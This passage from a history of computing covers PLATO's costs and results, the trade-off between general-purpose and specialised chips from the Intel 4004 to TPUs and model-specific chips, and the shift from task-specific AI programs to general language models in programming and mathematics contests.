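The results in elementary schools were more mixed. In mathematics, PLATO improved children's calculation but not their grasp of concepts. The comparison may have favoured PLATO, since the teachers were volunteers with a history of trying new things, and the inner-city Chicago schools in the original plan had dropped out. In reading, PLATO had a negative effect. Slattow describes two likely causes: unreliable audio equipment, and a program that chose each child's next lesson, often from a wrong estimate of what the child already knew. Teachers could do little to overrule the program, and the project eventually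 replaced it with a simpler system that teachers controlled.

Slattow nevertheless concluded that all available evidence showed PLATO to be educationally effective. The evidence from university physics supports the narrower claim that students using PLATO did as well in examinations as those in ordinary classes, with less class time. In *The legacy of PLATO and TICCIT for learning with computers*, Hagler and Marcy (2000) judged that neither PLATO nor TICCIT, a rival system the foundation also funded, was a success, though both did much to advance teaching with computers.

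### Fifty cents an hour

Daniel Alpert, who had headed the laboratory where PLATO began, suggested in 1969 that PLATO IV could cut the cost of an hour at a terminal to 50 cents. Slattow gives the original target as about $1 an hour in 1976 money and the actual cost as $2 to $4. A Ford Foundation officer put the actual cost at $10 at about the same time. These estimates probably covered different things, but by any of them PLATO missed its target by a wide margin.

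Part of the reason was that PLATO was much smaller than planned. The planners had hoped for 4,000 terminals and ten million hours of use a year. By 1976 PLATO had fewer than a quarter of the terminals and a little over a million hours, so the cost of the central computer was spread over far fewer hours.

Control Data, which had supplied the computers, bought the rights to sell PLATO in 1976 and had spent about $900 million on the system by 1984. Woolley counts more than 100 PLATO systems around the world by 1985. The University of Illinois Distributed Museum places them on campuses, but Driscoll cites a 1984 count of 75 systems, 50 of them in industry, that excludes Control Data's own training centres. William Norris, the head of Control Data, had expected companies to be better customers than schools because companies had to watch the cost of training.

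Bitzer blamed the disappointing sales largely on how Control Data ran the business. He told Hochheiser that many of the salesmen knew how to sell large computers but not education, and that the company had picked some of them because they were doing little else. Control Data sometimes gave a school free terminals for a year and then charged more than the school could afford. At most sites outside the state, the company also let Illinois add only four terminals, although Bitzer thought a college needed about sixteen to use PLATO well. The University of Hawaii, which was paying $50,000 a year for its telephone line to Illinois, wanted to try sixteen terminals before buying a system. Control Data objected at first but then agreed, and Hawaii bought a system.

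Lessons were expensive too. Control Data paid outside authors $300,000 for a physics course. Illinois already had a successful one, which Bitzer thought its authors could have adapted for $20,000. The company calculated that even if every possible student took its course at $20 an hour, it would need ten years to recover the money. Bitzer was a partner and a competitor of Control Data, so his account may be unfair to its managers. But $20 an hour was forty times the price Alpert had hoped for, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

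Cheap microcomputers, built around a processor on a single chip, then removed the main reason for sharing a large computer. By Driscoll's estimate, a PLATO terminal cost a school about $4,150 a year, including $2,500 for the connection but excluding telephone charges. The Apple II went on sale in 1977 for about $1,300 without a screen, and its owner could use it without paying by the hour. From 1982 Control Data began to separate its lessons from its own computers, and later sold versions for Apple and IBM microcomputers. Many of the large PLATO systems shut down in the late 1980s.

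A standalone microcomputer could run a lesson, but it could not connect its user to a thousand others. Ray Ozzie, Tim Halvorsen and Len Kawell, who had worked in the PLATO laboratory in the 1970s, later developed Lotus Notes. It gave offices with networked microcomputers something very like the message areas the three had known at Illinois.

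## General chips, specialised chips and the swing between them, 1971 to 2026

The microcomputers that replaced PLATO's terminals became possible when engineers fitted a whole processor onto one chip, called a microprocessor. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, was the first on general sale, and Intel had originally designed it to fill an order for calculator parts.

### A calculator made from a program

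In April 1969 Intel, a seven-month-old Californian company, agreed to make chips for a Japanese firm that sold calculators under the name Busicom. The firm planned several different chips, including one each for decimal arithmetic, timing and printer control. Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed the 4004, put the total at seven in their 1996 history of the project. Intel's *The Chip that Changed the World* puts it at twelve, and IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame* gives eight but lists only seven.

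According to the designers, Busicom meant to use the same chips in calculators, billing machines and cash registers, so its design already read a program from a memory chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) describe a narrower plan in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, writing that Busicom wanted a chip that would do only what the calculator needed. Busicom's design did use specialised instructions, though, and carrying them out took complicated circuits.

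Ted Hoff, Intel's contact for the Japanese engineers, was surprised to find the calculator's logic more complex than that of the general-purpose computers he had used. He suggested replacing each complicated instruction with a short program of simple ones. One chip would carry out the simple instructions on four bits at a time, enough for one decimal digit, and memory chips would hold the programs that made it a calculator. Busicom's team objected that some functions would take up too much memory and that the processor could not synchronise with outside events. Stanley Mazor of Intel answered the first objection with a 20-byte program that let the chip read more compact instructions. Masatoshi Shima of Busicom proposed a conditional branch that depended on a signal from outside the chip.

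Busicom's managers chose Intel's design that October. The finished 4004 had about 2,300 transistors and carried out roughly 100,000 instructions a second. Each calculator used one 4004 and nine supporting chips. To offer a square-root function, Busicom added one more memory chip that held the program for it.

The contract gave Busicom exclusive rights, and many people at Intel thought the 4004 was good for little except calculators. Federico Faggin, who led the chip's detailed design, showed otherwise by using a 4004 to run the machine that tested 4004s. When Busicom ran short of money and needed lower prices, Intel agreed to lower them in exchange for the right to sell the chips for any use except desktop calculators.

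The designers expected microprocessors to be used mainly to control other equipment, and most are. By the mid-1990s the industry was making a few billion microcontrollers a year. A microcontroller combines a processor and memory on one chip, and the one in a microwave oven runs the same program for as long as it is used. The oven is a special-purpose machine, but its maker can use a general-purpose chip instead of paying to design a new one.

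### Spreading the cost of a design

Most of a chip's cost comes before the factory makes the first one. Thompson and Spanuth put the initial cost of a custom chip at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing methods of 2018, or $30 million with older ones. An initial cost of $30 million adds $3,000 to the price of each chip if the maker sells 10,000, and $3 if it sells ten million. A general-purpose processor can reach ten million sales far more easily than a specialised one because it suits every kind of customer.

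The sales then pay for a better processor, which attracts new customers, whose purchases fund the next one. Economists see this cycle as typical of a general-purpose technology. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade. By one estimate, processors became 400,000 times as fast between 1971 and 2016.

Electric motors became more specialised, while computer chips became more general. In the 1910s the Hamilton Beach company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other appliances. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Today nearly every appliance has its own motor, from 4 watts in a small fan to 1,400 in a blender. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the difference was speed of improvement. No motor became powerful enough for a blender while staying cheap enough for a fan.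 The performance of general-purpose processors, however, grew by 52 per cent a year between 1985 and 2005, or tenfold every five to six years, so a customer who wanted a faster chip usually did best to wait for them to improve.

### AI machines that lost their lead

Several groups built specialised AI hardware in these years anyway. Most American AI researchers of the 1980s programmed in Lisp, a language in which the same name can stand for a number, a word or a list. An ordinary computer running Lisp needed extra instructions to check that two items were numbers before adding them. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each item to mark its type, and its circuits checked those bits during the addition. Symbolics and other companies sold these machines, often for $70,000 or more.

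By 1988 the industry had made perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines. Workstations with ordinary microprocessors sold in far greater numbers, and by the late 1980s they could run Lisp about as well for much less money. The Lisp machine business collapsed, partly because of this competition and partly because customers had lost faith in expert systems, the rule-based AI programs that many had bought the machines to run. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

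Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion on it over the next decade. The aim was to build a computer in which up to about 1,000 processors would work together on logical inference, making between 100 million and a billion inferences a second. That was at least a thousand times what typical computers of the time could do. The researchers built machines with hundreds of processors, but they programmed them in unusual logic languages and found hardly any commercial users. By 1992 ordinary workstations, which could run existing software, had become much faster.

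Neural networks had specialised hardware too. Google's paper *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes SPERT-II, a workstation with a custom chip that speech researchers used from 1995. It trained networks 20 times as fast as a standard workstation, but only 25 went into service. Ordinary processors were improving by 52 per cent a year, so they would close a 20-fold gap in about seven years. Hooker blames the failure of such projects on the cost of custom chips and the lack of shared software and of a consumer market to pay for the next version.

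### When smaller transistors stopped being faster

Engineers made processors faster for decades largely by shrinking their transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The limit was heat. In slides on the end of this era, Hennessy (2019) gives a processor's power as

power = frequency × C × V²

where C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge each switching moves at a given voltage, and V is the voltage.

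If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, its capacitance halves too. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to an eighth. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch twice as often, so the chip does eight times as much switching for the same power. This is called Dennard scaling, after an IBM engineer.

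This scaling broke down around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leak grows quickly as the voltage at which they switch falls. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, each switch takes half as much energy as before instead of an eighth, so the chip needs four times the power and would overheat. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but stopped raising the clock speed.

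According to slides by Thompson (2020), processor clock speeds rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but a typical chip that year had six processors, or cores, running at 4 gigahertz. Extra cores help only if a programmer can divide the job between them. By Thompson's figures, performance improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003, 23 per cent from 2003 to 2011, 12 per cent from 2011 to 2015 and 4 per cent from 2015 to 2018.

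### When a custom chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many custom chips a maker has to sell before customers do better with them than with general-purpose ones. They compared a period when the performance a dollar could buy rose by 48 per cent a year (2000 to 2004) with one when it rose by 8 per cent (2008 to 2013):

| Speed of the custom chip compared with a general-purpose one | Sales needed at 48 per cent a year | Sales needed at 8 per cent a year |
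|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

They assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to make. Design adds $50 to each general-purpose chip, for a total of $100. Designing a custom chip costs $30 million, which adds about $180 to each chip if 167,000 are sold, for a total of $230. Customers replace general-purpose chips every four years, so $230 would cover 9.2 years of general-purpose chips (4 × 230 ÷ 100).

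For the same money, then, a customer can use one custom chip for 9.2 years or a series of improving general-purpose chips. The custom chip has to match the series' average performance over that time, which is

((1 + g)<sup>T</sup> − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

times the performance of the first chip in the series, where g is the yearly improvement and T is the number of years. At 48 per cent a year, general-purpose chips would be 37 times as fast by the end and about 10 times as fast on average, so the custom chip must be 10 times as fast to break even. At 8 per cent, the average is about 1.5, and a much less impressive custom chip would do.

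The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact thresholds. With sales of 27,000, each custom chip would cost about $1,160, and the formula assumes that its buyer would use it for 46 years. If buyers replaced both kinds of chip every four years, a tenfold speed-up would justify paying up to $1,000 for a custom chip. A maker could reach that price with sales of about 32,000 at either rate of progress. Slower progress in general-purpose chips would still help custom chips, which take two to three years to develop, according to Hooker. In two and a half years, general-purpose chips would improve 2.7-fold at the old rate but only 1.2-fold at the new one.

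The cost of rewriting software raises the number of chips needed to justify a custom design. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program for a new chip costs about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Some jobs gain too little from custom circuits to justify them at any volume. A later version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* gives databases as an example, and says that scientists with rare calculations could never buy enough chips to justify a design. Cloud companies can help smaller users by paying for a chip and renting it out.

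Thompson and Spanuth expect the old cycle to reverse. As customers leave for custom chips, general-purpose processors earn less money for research and improve more slowly, which drives away more customers. This may be too pessimistic, because both kinds of chip are made in the same factories. Demand for AI accelerators has paid for much of the recent progress in manufacturing, and makers of general-purpose processors can use the same methods.

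### Where a general-purpose processor's energy goes

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011, first presented in 2010), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues measured how much extra energy a processor uses because it is programmable. A set of four general-purpose processors used 500 times as much energy to compress high-definition video as a chip designed only for compressing video.

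Much of the work in encoding video is finding where each small block of the picture was in an earlier frame, so that the file can record the movement instead of the block. The encoder tries many positions, and at each one it subtracts the old brightness of every dot from the new one and adds up the differences, ignoring minus signs. Each of these operations uses small whole numbers and needs less than a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), but the processor used about 140 picojoules for an average instruction. Nearly all of that energy went into fetching and decoding the instruction, moving numbers in and out of storage, and coordinating the processor's parts.

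The researchers then specialised the processors in stages. First they added instructions, like those in many commercial processors, that did the same operation on up to 18 numbers at once. This cut energy use tenfold, but the processors still used 50 times as much energy as the video chip, and about 90 per cent of the energy they used went on overheads.

Next they added circuits for particular steps of video compression. One compared 256 pixels in a single instruction, and the storage beside it could shift the block by one pixel without fetching it again. With these additions the processors used only about three times as much energy as the video chip, and they could still run other programs. But each step needed two or three special units, and designing them required engineers who understood both the hardware and the compression method. Hameed and colleagues admitted that some might say they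 were "just building an ASIC in our processor", where an ASIC is a chip designed for one application.

Video compression suits specialised chips unusually well. Floating-point arithmetic takes about ten times as much energy as the small sums used in video compression, so the overheads of a general-purpose chip matter less. Custom arithmetic circuits also save little when most of the energy goes into reading memory. The 500-fold gap therefore applies to simple, repetitive arithmetic, which is mostly what neural networks consist of.

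### Graphics chips and the wheel of reincarnation

The most successful AI accelerators grew out of chips for computer games. Their development repeated a pattern that T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described in 1968 in *On the Design of Display Processors*. Early computers had to redraw every dot on the screen many times a second, and the picture vanished whenever the processor did other work. Engineers therefore built a separate circuit that read a list of dots from memory and drew them.

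Myer and Sutherland then let the circuit jump to another part of the list, so that it could draw the letter A in many places from one description. They next added circuits for drawing lines, then arithmetic, then conditions. Each addition made sense, but they found that they had designed a second general-purpose computer, and they felt the need to add a simpler circuit to take over its drawing. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation". They concluded that extra computing power should serve the whole system, not only the display.

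Graphics cards for games in the 1990s had fixed functions. They took a scene made of triangles, worked out which dots each triangle covered, and coloured the dots from stored pictures. Game designers could choose the pictures and the lights but not the method. From 2001, cards such as Nvidia's GeForce 3 could run short programs that changed how they placed the triangles and coloured the dots. Their makers called these programmable cards graphics processing units, or GPUs.

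Scientists noticed that a GPU did the same calculation for thousands of pixels at once, so they rewrote their own calculations as graphics tasks, using colours to represent numbers. This was so awkward that few people tried it. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let scientists program GPUs in a version of C, a common programming language.

Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel processor that does 28 calculations at once with an Nvidia GPU that does 3,584 at about a third of the speed. When work can be split into independent parts, the GPU can do roughly 40 times as much in the same time. It is slower when each step depends on the last result, partly because its nearest memory takes at least six times as many clock cycles to supply data. GPUs had become more general than earlier graphics cards but were still far less general than ordinary processors. In 2017 Nvidia specialised them again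 for neural networks by adding circuits that only multiply small grids of numbers.

Programmers still argue about whether the wheel is turning. In the mailing-list discussion *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), Rob Pike, a veteran of Bell Labs, suggested that it had been stuck for about a decade. Another member replied that the history of GPUs showed it "rolling decade after decade". The second view fits the hardware better, because GPUs were put to a new use in that decade and then gained special circuits for it.

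### The hardware lottery

GPUs became important to AI in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. It got 16.4 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best program of 2011. Its designers trained it on GPUs, which could train a much larger network than ordinary processors could in the same time. Every later winner also used neural networks and GPUs.

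Hooker calls this a win in the "hardware lottery", her name for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the methods behind AlexNet by 1989, including the usual way of training a network with several layers. These methods needed huge numbers of multiplications that could run in parallel, which ordinary processors handled badly. Rule-based AI suited the computers and programming languages of the day, and Hooker thinks this partly explains why it dominated research for so long.

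Besides fast hardware, AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989. SPERT-II gave its users a 20-fold speed-up in the 1990s, but no breakthrough like AlexNet followed. Even so, SPERT-II was far slower than a GPU of 2012. Hooker concedes that nobody can rerun history with different machines. The case for a hardware lottery is strongest on timing, because it is hard to see how anyone could have trained AlexNet twenty years earlier.

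Hooker also worries about ideas that are poorly suited to today's accelerators. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators, whose designers concentrated on multiplying grids of numbers. A researcher might abandon a good idea because the early tests take too long. Since a new chip is profitable only if it stays in use for more than about three years, manufacturers have good reason to keep designing for methods that customers already use.

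### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed custom chips since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare computers at almost no cost. In 2013 they estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised speech. Google had a custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), designed, built and running 15 months after the project began, and it went into service in 2015. The TPU ran trained networks, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

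A neural network consists mainly of weighted sums. If two inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 4 and 5, the sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5, or 23. The TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 units, or 65,536 in all. Each unit multiplied two small whole numbers and added the result to a running total. The weights stayed in place while the inputs moved across the grid and the totals moved down it, so the chip could read an input from memory once and use it 256 times. Babbage's Difference Engine had saved effort in a similar way.

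The chip also left out most of the machinery that ordinary processors use to predict what a program will need next. Control circuits took up only 2 per cent of its area. It had about a dozen instructions, and an ordinary server sent them to the chip, so it did not have to fetch them itself.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks typical of Google's work. On average it was about 15 times as fast as a GPU of the same period and 29 times as fast as an Intel processor. Per watt, it did 29 times as much work as the GPU and 83 times as much as the Intel processor. The comparison with Intel overstates the TPU's advantage, because the TPU used 8-bit whole numbers while the Intel chip mostly used floating-point arithmetic. The engineers rewrote only one of the Intel programs for 8-bit numbers, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If every program had gained as much, the TPU would still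 have done 12 to 24 times as much work per watt as the Intel processor.

The TPU could handle several different applications because they all relied on the same kind of arithmetic. Google used it for translation, ranking search results and AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

### Chips for one architecture and one model

Specialised circuits had spread well beyond AI by then. Thompson and Spanuth reported in 2018 that general-purpose processors took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip. That year, specialised processors for the first time supplied more than half of the computing power added to the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers.

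By 2026 Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had their own AI accelerators in their data centres, alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Demand was no longer an obstacle to specialised chips. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. At a million chips, this order alone would match the highest of Thompson and Spanuth's thresholds and exceed the others.

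In 2024 the start-up Etched took specialisation further when it announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Etched said that a server with eight of these chips could run a 70-billion-weight model from Meta at more than 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second. The chips would be useless if researchers replaced the transformer with a very different type of network.

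Loukides (2022), in *The General Purpose Pendulum*, imagined design tools that might one day produce "GPT-3 on a chip", after an early OpenAI language model, though he added that it would probably take a few thousand chips. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas showed a chip with a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch the model's weights from memory. An accelerator normally has to read all eight billion of them from memory to produce each token for a single user. Memory speed already limited four of Google's six test networks in 2015. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second. To match that at one byte per weight, an ordinary accelerator would have to read about 136 trillion bytes a second.

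The drawback is that the model is fixed once the chip is made, although users can load small adjustments to it. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when Taalas showed the chip. The company said it could produce a chip for a new model in about two months by changing only two layers of wiring. Even so, each version has to earn back its cost before customers want a better model, just as the Lisp machines had to earn back theirs before workstations caught up.

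### General models on specialised chips

Hardware has therefore become more specialised while AI models have become more general. Both are possible because a model can do many kinds of task using the few kinds of arithmetic that a specialised chip does well. A language model, for example, uses the same multiplications and the same weights to translate a letter as to write a program, and only the input text differs.

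The Taalas chip is an extreme case of specialised hardware doing general-purpose work. It can run only one model, but its users can ask that model for a recipe, a poem or a few lines of code. ENIAC became closer to today's AI systems after its conversion in 1948, because fixing its wiring made it easier to move between tasks. A microwave oven has the opposite arrangement, with a general-purpose processor running a program for one job.

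Specialised hardware can still restrict which general models people build. A new type of network may learn more from less data, but if it runs slowly on accelerators, its inventors will struggle to train a version large enough to prove it. AI companies also have less freedom to change methods once they have bought a million chips suited to their current one. Software reduces this risk to some extent. Programs for the first TPU were 100 to 1,500 lines long, in a language that also worked on GPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. But these chips are all good at the same arithmetic, so moving between them is much easier than moving to a kind of AI that needs chips good at something else.

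## From one AI program per task to one model for many, 1957 to 2026

AI researchers wanted a general program long before anyone could build a general model. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. In 1957 they began another, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would solve every kind of problem with a single method.

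### The General Problem Solver

GPS compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference between them, and looked in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action was not yet possible, the program took the missing condition as its next goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this in 1959 with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. The next goal is therefore to get a battery, which a repair shop has.

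This method is not specific to logic or cars. By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had applied GPS to eleven tasks, including integration, parsing sentences and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. For each task, however, a person had to write out the objects, the possible actions, the kinds of difference and the actions that reduce each kind. This is easy for a puzzle with six people and a boat, but for medicine it would have meant writing down most of what a doctor knows.

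GPS also could not deal well with large problems. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and the program could avoid searching most of them only if somebody had given it a good table of differences. It was general in much the same way as a Turing machine. People could in principle set it up for almost anything, but the effort required rose steeply with the difficulty of the problem.

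### Expert systems and learning from examples

The next generation of researchers gave up generality and concentrated on knowledge. They built expert systems, each of which applied rules of the form "if these things are true, then this is probably true" to a single field. Mycin, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for diagnosing and treating serious infections. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, eight specialists judged Mycin's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent.

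Mycin was useless for any other task, but its developers could remove its rules and keep the part that applied them. With new rules, that part became a system for lung disease. Writing the rules took the most work. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts and the engineers who interviewed them could spend years or even decades on one system. Rules that made sense individually often gave strange results together. When customers lost faith in expert systems in the late 1980s, the market for Lisp machines collapsed too.

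Machine learning replaced the rules with examples. To predict pneumonia, for instance, researchers collected the records of patients with and without it, chose the features that might matter, and used a program to find the weights that gave the fewest errors. Later, deep networks such as AlexNet learned the features from raw images. But a network trained to recognise pneumonia could do nothing else, so a hospital that wanted to detect fractures had to collect and label new images.

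### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used circuits designed specifically for chess. Its 480 custom chips generated moves and evaluated positions, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second. With advice from grandmasters, the engineers had built some 8,000 features of a chess position, such as the safety of the king, into the chips, which would have been no help in playing draughts.

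Go was harder because it offers far more moves at each turn, and nobody could write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, trained the neural networks of its program AlphaGo on 30 million positions from human games, then improved the program by having it play itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

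DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, needed only the rules of a game to learn to play it. Given a position, its network estimated who would win and gave each move a probability. A search used these numbers to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network had. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the game's result, and repeated this over millions of games. After nine hours of training for chess, with 5,000 of Google's TPUs playing the practice games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest, examining about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 60 million.

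The same method also produced champion programs for Go and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. AlphaZero was therefore a general method for making specialised players. It was also limited to tasks that a computer could simulate exactly and score with certainty, which rules out most paid work.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error learning that AlphaZero used, drew a general conclusion from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then stalls. The breakthrough eventually comes, he argued, from general methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer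 vision.

He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. A learning method gains from every improvement in hardware, while the benefit of a clever rule stays more or less fixed. Customers in the 1990s who waited for faster general-purpose processors instead of ordering custom chips also gained from better hardware.

Deep Blue fits the lesson less well than Sutton implied, because it combined a huge search with thousands of handmade features. The lesson is also about methods and does not settle whether one trained system should do many tasks. AlphaZero was fully consistent with Sutton's advice, yet a copy trained for chess could not play Go.

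### A prompt in place of a training set

In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did many tasks with one set of weights. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, using about 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. That task includes many others. For example, a page may print a French sentence after its English original, or an answer after an exam question, and a model can predict these passages well only if it learns something about translation and the subject of the exam.

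Understanding an ordinary sentence can require knowledge of the world. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* compares "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet" with the same sentence ending in "tired". The word "it" means the road in the first and the chicken in the second, and a model has to distinguish the two to predict what comes next. The article reports a conjecture that next-word prediction happened to be at the right level of difficulty, with almost unlimited free data. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word in the text is the right answer.

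Users could then get the model to do a task by writing the beginning of a text that the right answer would continue. After "bread: pain, milk: lait, apple:", the most likely next word is "pomme". The examples are only input and do not change the model's weights, just as Turing's universal machine took the rules of the machine it imitated as input. A company that wanted to sort complaints from compliments could write a few examples in a minute instead of collecting thousands of labelled letters and training a model on them.

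In 2020, general models were clearly more convenient than specialised ones but usually performed worse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) compared GPT-3 with models that other researchers had trained for particular tests. GPT-3 answered 71.2 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly after seeing 64 examples in the prompt, while the best specialised system got 68.0 per cent, even though it could look things up. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best specially trained model. It did no better than chance on one of those tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right.

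OpenAI later trained its models on examples of people following instructions, so that users could ask for what they wanted. In 2024 it added reinforcement learning that rewarded models for correct answers, which trained them to work through problems at length before replying.

### Hand-built strategy in a programming contest

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an unusually direct comparison, because the company built both the specialised and the more general system. The specialised one, o1-ioi, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It began as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and received extra training on programming. The engineers also designed a strategy for the contest:

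1. They divided each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote code to produce 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
3. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier contests, ranked the groups. It penalised programs that failed tests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

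OpenAI's later model o3 had no such strategy. The researchers gave it each whole problem, collected 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. They also ran the systems on past contests from CodeForces, a website where programmers compete for ratings:

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
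| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the published tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points, and more than half of that gain came from simply discarding programs that failed the published tests. o3 then gained another 510 points without the hand-built strategy. At the IOI, where a gold medal took about 360 points out of 600, o1-ioi scored 213, and o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems. The strategy was useful, since 50 submissions chosen at random from o1-ioi's programs would have scored only 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, which shows that it had generated good programs that the strategy often failed to select.

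o3 had taken over part of the engineers' method. For problems where it was hard to tell if an answer was right, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and checked that the two agreed on small cases. Nobody had told it to do this.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 had also received much more training than o1. OpenAI reported no result for o3 with the hand-built strategy, which might have helped it too. Other researchers have found that such strategies still work well for weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, also used grouping, ranking and submission in turn, and brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026)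 describes a complete process for specialising models, from selecting practice problems to repeatedly correcting the answers. A team that can't afford the largest general model can still use these methods to improve a weaker one considerably in one field.

### The Mathematical Olympiad and research mathematics

Google DeepMind's systems went through a similar change at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 the company entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*, human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages. The two systems solved four problems for 28 points, one short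 of a gold medal. They took 19 seconds over the geometry problem and up to three days over others.

In 2025 DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model, to attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold that year, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad*. Only about 8 per cent of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An experimental OpenAI model also solved five problems. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that the company had not used "narrow, task-specific methodology".

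These models were not entirely general-purpose. DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some hints about the Olympiad. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that researchers tried publicly available models on the same problems and none scored more than 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. Specialised systems also kept up. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the 2025 problems too. Gemini's advantage was that it didn't need people to translate the problems into Lean. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks at that year's Olympiad, according to NDTV.

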